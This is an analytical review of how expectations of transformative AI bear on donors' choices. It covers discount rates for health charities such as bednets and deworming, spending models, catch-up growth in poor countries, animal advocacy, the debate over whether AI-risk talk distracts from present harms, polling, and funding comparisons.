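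In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) denied that harming people is easier than helping them. A passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 probably saved all 290 people aboard, and a vaccine can go on saving lives for generations. He added that incompetent people could cause a disaster as easily as wicked ones, and that people would die from preventable causes while everyone waited for moral enhancement. He thought cognitive enhancement was the best defence against most of these dangers, and that better reasoning would also correct some of the false beliefs behind prejudice.

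Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that improving people's motives biologically would require great scientific advances, so holding back cognitive enhancement might also hold back moral enhancement. She thinks humanity might need more capable scientists to survive climate change. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree that delay would threaten both kinds of enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* argues further that the two aims are not fully separable, because a person needs certain moral goods to think well.

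Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that the Detroit passenger could save lives only because someone else had put them in danger, and that such situations are rare. But they denied wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and asked why people could not pursue both moral and cognitive enhancement. This removes most of the practical disagreement but leaves the problem of timing, since more capable scientists might invent new weapons before anyone finds a way to improve people's motives.

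Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harming is easier than helping, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Almost anyone can injure a patient with a knife, but operating successfully takes a great deal of knowledge, so he thinks extra intelligence does more for people who are trying to help. For weapons, Persson and Savulescu have the better argument, because a single attacker may be enough to cause disaster. AI is different if the main danger comes from well-meaning developers who misjudge their own systems, since better judgement might correct that mistake and better motives would not.

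Yudkowsky and Soares expect few problems with the motives of enhanced researchers if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain ability gradually and work in a well-designed institution. Those safeguards suit adult volunteers, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks embryos are the most practical place to start, also assumes that everyone would have access to the technology. Embryo enhancement, the method with the clearest technical path, therefore gives funders the least control over who becomes more capable.

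### Reasons that do not depend on AI

Yudkowsky and Soares consider modest enhancement worth having for its own sake. More capable scientists and officials could help with disease, crop failure and climate change. Benson-Tilsen notes that nearly all the technology for selecting or editing embryos for intelligence could also reduce their risk of disease. Someone who rejects every argument about AI could still fund enhancement for these reasons.

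Most of the arguments for funding reprogenetics are weaker if superintelligence arrives early. If AI goes badly, children born using reprogenetics may not live to benefit. If AI goes well, it may soon provide better treatments anyway, which also weakens the case for drug discovery.

Benefits that begin at birth lose much less of their expected value than benefits that begin decades later. Suppose superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and its arrival would end the benefit of preventing an illness, through either a cure or a catastrophe. For a child born now, preventing an illness that would last from birth to age ten keeps about 76 per cent of its expected value, while preventing one that would last from 60 to 70 keeps less than 4 per cent.

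Iodised salt has early benefits of this kind. Where people still lack iodine, a donor who wants to improve children's cognitive ability and expects advanced AI soon should fund iodised salt rather than new reproductive technology.

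## Health, poverty and animal charities if transformative AI may come soon

The arithmetic that favours iodised salt over embryo selection also applies to charities that fight disease, poverty and cruelty to animals. Many of their donors care mainly about present suffering rather than the far future. Transformative AI matters to them because it may cut short a programme's benefits.

Suppose a programme yields one unit of benefit a year for 30 years. With no disruption, it is worth 30 units. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that AI arrives and ends the benefit, the programme is worth about 15 units, and at 10 per cent it is worth fewer than 9. AI could end the benefit by killing the people the programme helps or by making them so well off that they no longer need it.

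The loss is greatest for programmes whose benefits come late. GiveWell, for example, values deworming largely because treated children may earn more as adults. The table shows how much of each programme's benefit would come before transformative AI, under illustrative assumptions about timing.

| Programme | Years in which it helps | 5% yearly hazard | 10% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1 to 3 | 90% | 81% |
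| Deworming | 8 to 47 | 29% | 11% |
| Schooling for a young child | 12 to 51 | 24% | 7% |
| Research on a new treatment | 15 to 44 | 24% | 7% |

Deworming's cost-effectiveness relative to bednets falls by a factor of about three at a 5 per cent hazard and nearly eight at 10 per cent. A donor who thought deworming five times as cost-effective as bednets before considering AI should still choose deworming at 5 per cent, but switch to bednets at 10 per cent.

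The bednet row counts only the years of protection. But a child whom a bednet saves from malaria this year is still alive when AI arrives, and loses the benefit only if AI kills her. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year and a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone when it does, a child who would otherwise live another 60 years can still expect to live about 52.

### GiveWell's discount rate

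GiveWell allows for disruption in its annual discount rate of 4 per cent. Of this, 1.4 points are for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a change in the economy prevents future benefits. Another 1.7 points reflect rising incomes, which make extra money matter less later. The remaining 0.9 points are for benefits that GiveWell does not count directly, such as lower stress, and that probably compound over time.

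In 2022, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is transformative AI) argued that 1.4 points were too few. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had recently given even odds of transformative AI by 2040, which implies a constant hazard *x* such that:

(1 − *x*)<sup>18</sup> = 0.5

The implied chance of transformative AI arriving is 3.8 per cent a year. The median forecast in a survey of 738 experts was 2059, which implies 1.9 per cent a year. Both rates exceed GiveWell's whole allowance, which also has to cover wars, pandemics and everything else.

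The post suggested a discount rate of 7 per cent for someone who accepted Cotra's date and 5 per cent for someone who accepted the survey's. It estimated that these rates would cut the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45 and 19 per cent. The timing in the table above gives almost the same results. Forty years of extra income, starting in year eight, are worth 15.0 times one year's gain at a discount rate of 4 per cent, 12.2 times at 5 per cent and 8.3 times at 7 per cent. Adding Ord's 2026 forecast to the 4 per cent rate lowers the figure to about 6.5, less than half the value at 4 per cent alone.

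Uncertainty about the discount rate, however, raises the expected value of deworming. A companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, argued for using a range of possible rates instead of one. Deworming is worth 30.6 at a rate of 1 per cent and 8.3 at 7 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely, its expected value is 19.5, compared with 15.0 at the average rate of 4 per cent. A donor who is unsure whether AI is near should therefore not discount as if the average hazard were certain.

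GiveWell later paid Rethink Priorities to review its method. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, researched in 2023, recommended a small rise to 4.3 per cent because income was expected to grow faster, and left the 1.4 points unchanged. It noted that other organisations' estimates of existential risk ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 per cent a year. That comparison does not address the 2022 criticism, because AI could make a small rise in income irrelevant even if it killed no one.

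The review also shows a second way for AI to affect the rate. The part for rising incomes equals:

(*η* − 1) × *g*

Here *g* is yearly income growth and *η* measures how fast extra money loses value as people grow richer. With GiveWell's *η* of 1.59, this part of the discount rate is 2.0 percentage points at 3.3 per cent growth, and would be 10.6 points if AI raised growth to 18 per cent. If *η* is 1, a 10 per cent pay rise is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and this part of the rate is zero at any growth rate. GiveWell uses 1 to value income gains and 1.59 to set the discount rate, and Rethink Priorities advised it to choose one figure for both.

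*Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* argues that very rapid growth should make donors much less keen on deworming. But if *η* is 1, a 10 per cent rise in income adds the same amount to welfare however rich the recipient is, so growth does not reduce the benefit as long as a dewormed worker still earns 10 per cent more than she otherwise would. The income benefit disappears if machines do her job and she lives on the same government payment as everyone else.

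GiveWell discounts health benefits only for temporal uncertainty, at 1.4 per cent a year, so a healthy year 30 years from now counts for 66 per cent of one today. An income gain, discounted at 4 per cent, counts for 31 per cent. A reply to the 2022 post argued that donors to life-saving charities should discount only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe, not for the arrival of AI itself. A comment in *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk* spreads Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe evenly over a century, or about 0.2 per cent a year. The true figure may be several times higher in the years when AI arrives.

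The same reply pointed out that a child saved today might gain a far longer life. In the example of the child with 60 years ahead of her, a one-in-ten chance that AI gives her the 1,400 years Bostrom imagines would add about 130 years to her expected lifespan. Even a one-in-100 chance would add 13 years, more than the eight that the risk of catastrophe takes away. Most of the value of a bednet would then depend on medicine that nobody has invented. That is an odd basis for buying bednets, but the possibility does count against giving up on them because AI is near.

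GiveWell does not appear to have published its own forecast for transformative AI. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (January 2026), Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues were still discussing a rate of 4 per cent. GiveWell also assumes in its plans that its kind of work will be needed for some time. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it predicts grants of around $1 billion this year and says the total could be several times larger in future.

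### Fast and slow programmes

A discount rate can rank programmes, but it does not tell a funder how to divide a budget over time. Cook, who worked with Corlouer on the spending model for AI safety, built a simpler one for funders of global health and animal welfare. Fast programmes, such as supplying pain relief, help only in the year when the funder pays for them. Slow ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, go on helping for years. The funder chooses a spending schedule that maximises:

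*U* = ∫ [*F*(*t*) + *B*(*t*)] × *P*(*t*) × *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> d*t*

*F*(*t*) is the benefit of fast spending at time *t*, and *B*(*t*) is the gradually fading benefit of earlier slow spending. *P*(*t*) is the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, and *k* is a discount rate for other risks. Unspent money earns interest, and each kind of spending has diminishing returns. Cook adds a term for the chance that the funder gets a year's warning and spends everything left on fast programmes.

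Cook assumes that slow programmes do no further good once AGI arrives. In the model's main example, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. The example also assumes that money grows at 5 per cent, that the discount rate is 3 per cent, and that there is an even chance of a warning. Moving the median arrival date from 2040 to 2030 shifts spending towards fast programmes. Cook gives no general rule for the size of the shift, and describes the model as illustrative and sensitive to its inputs.

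A simplified version shows how soon AGI must be expected for a fast programme to do more good than a slow one. In it, the slow programme gives one unit of benefit in its first year and 5 per cent less each year after that, for a total of 20, while the fast one gives five units at once. The slow programme is better until the annual chance of AGI reaches about 16 per cent, which means an even chance of AGI within about four years. Someone with Ord's timeline should still fund the slow programme first. Cook's funder also funds some fast ones, partly because the best slow opportunities run out.

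### How soon AI would help the poorest

All these calculations assume that AI changes poor people's lives as soon as it arrives. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* received the reply that AI might have little effect on the poorest countries for years, and its author agreed that this weakened the argument.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates how far poor countries might lag behind rich ones in automating. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but not if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. Poor countries therefore automate later, once machines are cheaper. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in poor countries as in rich ones, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years. Past technologies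 suggest a similar figure; smartphones, for example, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

If the effects of transformative AI take ten years to reach poor countries, slow programmes regain much of their value. At a 5 per cent annual hazard, a programme that yields one unit a year for 30 years is worth about 22 units with the delay and 15 without it. Deworming keeps 48 per cent of its benefit instead of 29, and schooling 39 per cent instead of 24. The delay gives no protection against a catastrophe, which would reach poor countries as quickly as rich ones.

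Nobody knows how long the delay would be. *My AI Opinions*, which considers the economy in general, gives even odds that AI will be doing half of office-type jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90 per cent of them. The benefits may also be uneven. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) expects AI to help most with problems such as tropical disease and poor harvests. But AI could make repression easier for authoritarian governments, and automation could take away the low-wage manufacturing through which many countries have grown rich. The report concludes that ordinary health programmes remain important, since new drugs will still need clinics, trained staff and working supply chains.

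Someone who cares about poverty might do more good by shortening the delay. In its main scenario, Coefficient Giving assumes that rich economies automate over 15 years and that growth under full automation reaches 18 per cent a year. After 25 years, incomes in developing countries would be about a fifth of what they would be without the delay, though still far higher than today. Each year taken off the delay would be worth as much as saving 115 million lives.

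At $4,000 a life, a $10 million grant for bednets saves 2,500 people. By the model's figures, a grant of the same size would do as much good if it sped up adoption across the developing world by 11 minutes. As with AI safety grants, no one could tell whether the grant had moved the date by 11 minutes or not at all. The model also depends on robots that can do most physical work. In a rapid-progress scenario cited alongside the model, AI experts expected growth of only about 5 per cent in 2050.

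Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health and transformative AI offered $10 million to $30 million in 2026 for concrete preparations, such as building clinical trial networks in poor countries before AI-designed drugs need testing. These networks take years to build and would still be useful if AI progress stalled.

### Giving now or investing for the poor

A donor could also invest the money and give it later. Trammell's case for patient philanthropy relied on ordinary interest, but a 5 per cent yearly chance that transformative AI arrives would cancel out that interest if the money were useless afterwards.

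The newer argument is that shares in AI companies could rise much faster and the money would still be useful afterwards. In an online exchange, a reader named Caleb Maresca suggested that AI might replace nearly all human labour, leaving billions without wages or savings. Owners of capital would be rich, but the global poor own very little of it. A charity that had invested on their behalf would have far more to give them.

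Suppose a donor can either spend $4,000 to save a life now or invest it. The investment would grow 20-fold by the time AI has transformed rich countries, with an even chance that the donor can still use it. Investing would save more lives on average if saving a life at that point costs less than $40,000. That is plausible if malaria is still killing children in poor countries ten years after transformative AI arrives elsewhere. It is much less plausible if AI has ended the deaths that are cheap to prevent, or if many newly rich donors have already paid to prevent them. Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and warns that donors who save for a long time may come to care about other things.

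The biologist ScienceMon began the exchange by drawing the opposite conclusion in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025). ScienceMon argued that the time to give to global health is now, because there will be nobody to help in 2040 if superintelligence goes badly, and nobody will need much help if it goes wonderfully. The argument is sound for those two outcomes but ignores the unequal world that Maresca described. Another participant, Jackson Wagner, thought that a very large funder who expected AI soon should prepare for it rather than spend everything on quick relief. He did not apply this to individuals, whose gifts to good health charities he admired.

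The largest funder in this field is spending faster. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised to $1 billion a commitment that had been $175 million seven months earlier. AI was a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes safely, Coefficient Giving expects the world to become much richer and need less health aid, so a fixed health budget should be spent sooner. The main reason was that it expects other donors to give much more and use up the cheapest ways to save lives. It also wants charities to start hiring and expanding now so they can absorb that money.

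Faster spending means funding less cost-effective work. Coefficient Giving will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, up from about $50. It also concedes that the future money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive. Even so, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a further increase in November, including $2 billion for malaria. He says this is mainly because the donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, want to give more quickly.

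### What animal advocates should do

Many of animal charities' achievements are promises about the future, such as a restaurant chain's pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The animal charity Anima International wanted to know how AI might affect such work. Lizka and Ben_West (2025) spent about three days on the question. Their report, *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, divides the future into a fairly normal period and a transformed one that nobody can predict in detail.

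They recommend that advocates count the effects of an ordinary campaign only until the transformation, for instance by assuming a 10 per cent chance each year that the campaign becomes obsolete. An existing estimate for Anima's work in Poland assumed that corporate pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Allowing for AI reduced the median to nine years, which removes roughly three-quarters of the value of a pledge that helps the same number of hens each year.

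Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker in farm animal welfare, asked why the benefits should drop to nothing after AI's arrival. People might still want cheap, familiar food in a greatly changed world, and McDonald's might have no reason to abandon its cage-free policy. West replied that companies already use a 40 per cent rise in egg prices as an excuse to break such pledges, and that an economy-wide upheaval would give them a stronger one. Neither could put a firm probability on pledges surviving, but that probability greatly affects the expected benefit. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, someone who gives a 37-year pledge an even chance of surviving its arrival should count about 23 years of benefit, compared with nine if the benefits end when AI arrives.

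One response is to look for quicker results. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* notes that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, and suggests working directly with producers, as the Shrimp Welfare Project does to help farmers slaughter shrimp more humanely. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* estimated that this project would keep half its cost-effectiveness even if the world were certain to end in ten years. The post on animal advocacy nevertheless expresses the least optimism about this strategy, because pursuing quick wins may make factory farming less likely to end before transformative AI arrives.

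Others want to influence the transition. AI might soon make meat grown from cells cheaper than meat from animals, but a ban passed beforehand could keep it off the market for decades, so advocates could oppose such bans now. They could also try to make AI systems care about animals. Lizka and Ben_West think this is probably good but less clearly so than it looks, because companies may train later systems in completely different ways, and a system with fixed ideas about how to treat hens might keep farms going that would otherwise have disappeared. Lizka and Ben_West expect new technology to replace farm animals as tractors replaced oxen. Most remaining animals might then be wild ones that people keep because they value nature.

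The most demanding approach is to back only work that stays useful after the transformation. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* applies this test to both health and animal projects. Lizka and Ben_West found few projects that passed, and they refuse to fund a long shot just because the number of animals at stake might be enormous, since it could as easily do harm. They prefer flexible preparations, such as research, staff who understand AI, and money raised from AI investors. Advocates were still divided in March 2026, when the EA Forum scheduled a debate week on AGI and animals. One post that month argued that transformative AI is not a decisive reason to favour near-term animal welfare. Another argued that AI-driven clean meat would not solve the problem but should still change the movement's strategy.

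## Public attitudes and where the money goes

Funders of health and animal charities ask how superintelligence should change their plans, but some critics think people should spend far less time discussing it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied that the letter ignored the harm AI companies were already causing. It cited exploited workers, data taken without permission, large amounts of synthetic media, and power concentrated among a few people. DAIR wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

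Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have since made a broader argument that also applies to human enhancement. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their view that much of the drive to build human-level AI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its supporters use talk of safety to escape accountability. That history is a good reason to ask who would benefit from a project, particularly one that selects embryos, but a donor can't use it to judge whether a given safety grant would work.

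Critics object that talk of superintelligence diverts attention or money from present harms. It diverts attention if voters, journalists or officials care less about biased software after hearing about extinction, and money if a grant that would have paid for work on biased software goes to superintelligence research instead. Either can happen without the other. For example, one rich donor can move millions while public opinion stays the same. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, alleges both. He argues that governments set up taskforces for hypothetical systems while software already times warehouse workers' movements, and that young researchers go where the funding is.

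### Testing the effect on attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

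Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

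As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This is the best evidence for a distraction effect in the three experiments, but in the larger third experiment the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Based on the published figures, the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points at the 95 per cent confidence level.

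Participants in every group, including those who read a few headlines about extinction, also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, tested messages to learn what would get the public involved in AI policy. They concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively than messages about extinction. If they are right, people who want stricter rules for superintelligence may do better to talk about present harms.

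Hoes and Gilardi's results are limited evidence about budgets or laws. Their participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but a minister with one free week in the parliamentary calendar has to choose. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of coverage, and they were drawn from the public, not from the people who decide what foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

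### Laws and grants

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into premises and look for evidence for each. One premise is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. They think it more likely that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry. Another premise is that such talk leads politicians to concentrate on future systems. They cite a counterexample in California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru criticised.

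Both sides have cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan replies that it placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models. Both descriptions are accurate, so which side the order supports depends on whether one judges it by the topics it covered or by what it required of companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

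In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about the risk of human extinction from AI, it gave another $1.1 million over two years, about two-thirds more per year. Its yearly support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, roughly quadrupled over the same period. In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year pledge by ten foundations to fund work on subjects such as labour, education and democracy.

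These grants make it hard to believe that funders abandoned work on present harms. But nobody knows how much they would have given without the talk of superintelligence. They might have given more, or they might have given nothing if general alarm about AI was what prompted the grants.

A milder version of the objection is consistent with this evidence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that extreme risks are possible but that more urgent harms should come first, especially when research money is short. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects human-level AI as the sole focus. Both positions are about priorities, and a donor can weigh them against the case for safety research by comparing what the next dollar would achieve in each field.

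### What the polls measure

Americans are worried about how fast AI is developing and whether it threatens human survival. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey in which 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm.

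The wording of a question matters a great deal, because someone can be concerned about a threat they consider unlikely. A poll for Politico that month asked about the size of the risk instead. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Asked what to do, 48 per cent wanted to pause development, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

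These polls followed public warnings from current and former Anthropic employees, which may have raised the numbers. By contrast, Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52 per cent this June, the same as in 2023, after rising from 38 per cent in 2022.

A government cannot work out from these answers how much to spend. In the October survey, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten said the same of protecting workers. At least six in ten must therefore have said both, and the question did not make them choose between the two. The choice between pausing and continuing is closer to a trade-off, but many respondents may not have considered the drawbacks of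 a pause, such as later cures for disease.

Economists know far more about what people will pay for a smoke alarm than about what they would pay for protection from AI. Shulman and Thornley suggested that Americans might give $5 a year each to projects for later generations, but they meant this as an illustration and did not take the figure from a survey. A pollster could ask one group whether they would pay $100 a year in extra tax for ten years to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and ask other groups about $500 or $2,000. If people value their lives at the usual $10 million, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each of them, or $1,000 a year. If their answers were much lower, a good survey would have to find out whether they doubted the danger, doubted the programme, or could not make sense of such a small probability.

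### How much each field receives

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure this year, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, put all international aid for health at about $39 billion in 2025. The other fields lack a comparable total, so the table gives the sizes of individual grants and investments.

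| Field | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | $650 billion planned for 2026 | Infrastructure at four companies, for every use of AI. It leaves out all other companies. |
| Global health aid | $39 billion in 2025 | Aid from governments and private donors. It leaves out what poor countries spend on their own health services. |
| AI's effects on society | $100 million a year | The ten foundations' pledge, averaged over five years |
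| AI safety research | $40 million over five months of 2025 | One call for technical research by Coefficient Giving. It leaves out governments and AI companies. |
| Human enhancement | $650 million in 2025 | One round of investment in Neuralink, whose brain implants are so far for patients |

The last two rows are especially incomplete. AI companies employ many safety researchers but do not publish separate budgets for them, and some of their work, such as making a model follow instructions, also improves the product. Even if all safety research cost $1 billion a year, the four companies would be spending 650 times as much on infrastructure. The total for enhancement depends almost entirely on the definition. The world spends trillions of dollars a year on it if schooling counts, as it does in this subject. If only embryo editing counts, the total is small enough that one start-up, Preventive,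 attracted attention in 2025 by raising about $30 million.

The money in the rows is also not interchangeable. Investors pay for data centres because they expect a profit, and would not spend the money on bednets if the data centres were cancelled. Health aid fell by about $10 billion between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the US government cut its contribution. The fall is many times what philanthropists give to AI safety, so the prospect of superintelligence can explain very little of it.

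### Decisions that rest on a forecast

A few organisations have openly changed their priorities because they expect AI to advance quickly. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. It thought that such AI might plausibly arrive by 2030, that the stakes were enormous and that too few people were working on the problem. It kept its older pages on subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war, but most of its new work would be about AI.

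Critics worried that people suited to other causes would lose one of their main sources of advice, and that the charity would lose credibility if 2030 passed uneventfully. The first worry seems more serious. Under Ord's forecast, there is about an even chance that transformative AI comes after 2038, when a student who is now 20 will be 32 and have most of a career left. But there is also an 80 per cent chance that it takes more than five years, so the student would probably have time to train and do some useful safety work before then. Whether the shift was right depends on how many good advisers remain for people who choose other causes.

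Coefficient Giving increased its health budget partly because of its expectations about AI, so forecasts about AI can also move money towards other causes. Someone who looked only at its grants might have concluded that it had become less interested in AI.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has more money to allocate than either. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion, with no deadline, on curing diseases and on what it calls AI resilience. It compares AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry, which grew up to protect hospitals, banks and power grids once they depended on the internet. If the foundation expects AI to speed up medicine and create new dangers, it has reason to fund both.

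One critic argues that the foundation should spend much faster. He thinks established charities could quickly absorb $2 billion to $3 billion, and that a foundation that expects superintelligence by 2030 has little reason to keep the money. If malaria or similar programmes save a life for $10,000, twice his estimate of the current cost, $2.5 billion would save 250,000 people. If a tenth of the money were lost to fraud and waste, the rest would still save 225,000.

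Another commentator doubted that anyone can give away $25 billion well at short notice. Coefficient Giving took years to learn how to spend about $1 billion a year, and a new foundation may not be able to tell which experts to hire. Large sums also attract people who are good at sounding useful. These are strong reasons not to spend billions on AI safety, where it is hard to tell good research from bad, but much weaker reasons not to give the first few billion to health charities that other funders have already examined.

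The foundation also has a conflict of interest. Most of its wealth is in shares of OpenAI, whose products create some of the risks the foundation wants to reduce. Grants that make AI safer to use in hospitals may save lives and also help OpenAI sell to hospitals. The safest AI policy might sometimes lower the value of the shares that fund the grants.

### Why spending is poor evidence of what to do

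A company's budget reflects what it expects to earn. Suppose $100 billion of data centres has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $600 billion and otherwise brings in nothing. The expected profit is $20 billion, so investors may go ahead. If the project also raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 10,000, it adds 33,000 expected deaths in the United States alone. Valuing each life at $10 million, that is a loss of $330 billion, and hardly any of it appears in the company's accounts. The $650 billion is therefore evidence that some very well-informed people expect AI to be profitable, and possibly that they expect it to become much more capable, but it is not evidence that the world should spend so much.

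A foundation's budget is also hard to interpret. A foundation that gives a tenth of its money to AI safety may think a catastrophe is likely but see few good projects to fund, or it may think a catastrophe is unlikely but unusually easy to prevent. It may also be following its founder's wishes, or fixed shares it set for each cause years ago. Governments answer to voters, and the people most affected by an AI catastrophe or by malaria may have no vote in the country that pays.

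Spending figures are more useful for estimating the value of the next grant, because an extra dollar usually does more in a field that receives less. A donor still has to judge how much solving each problem is worth, and whether a field receives little money because others have overlooked it or because they found nothing worth funding.
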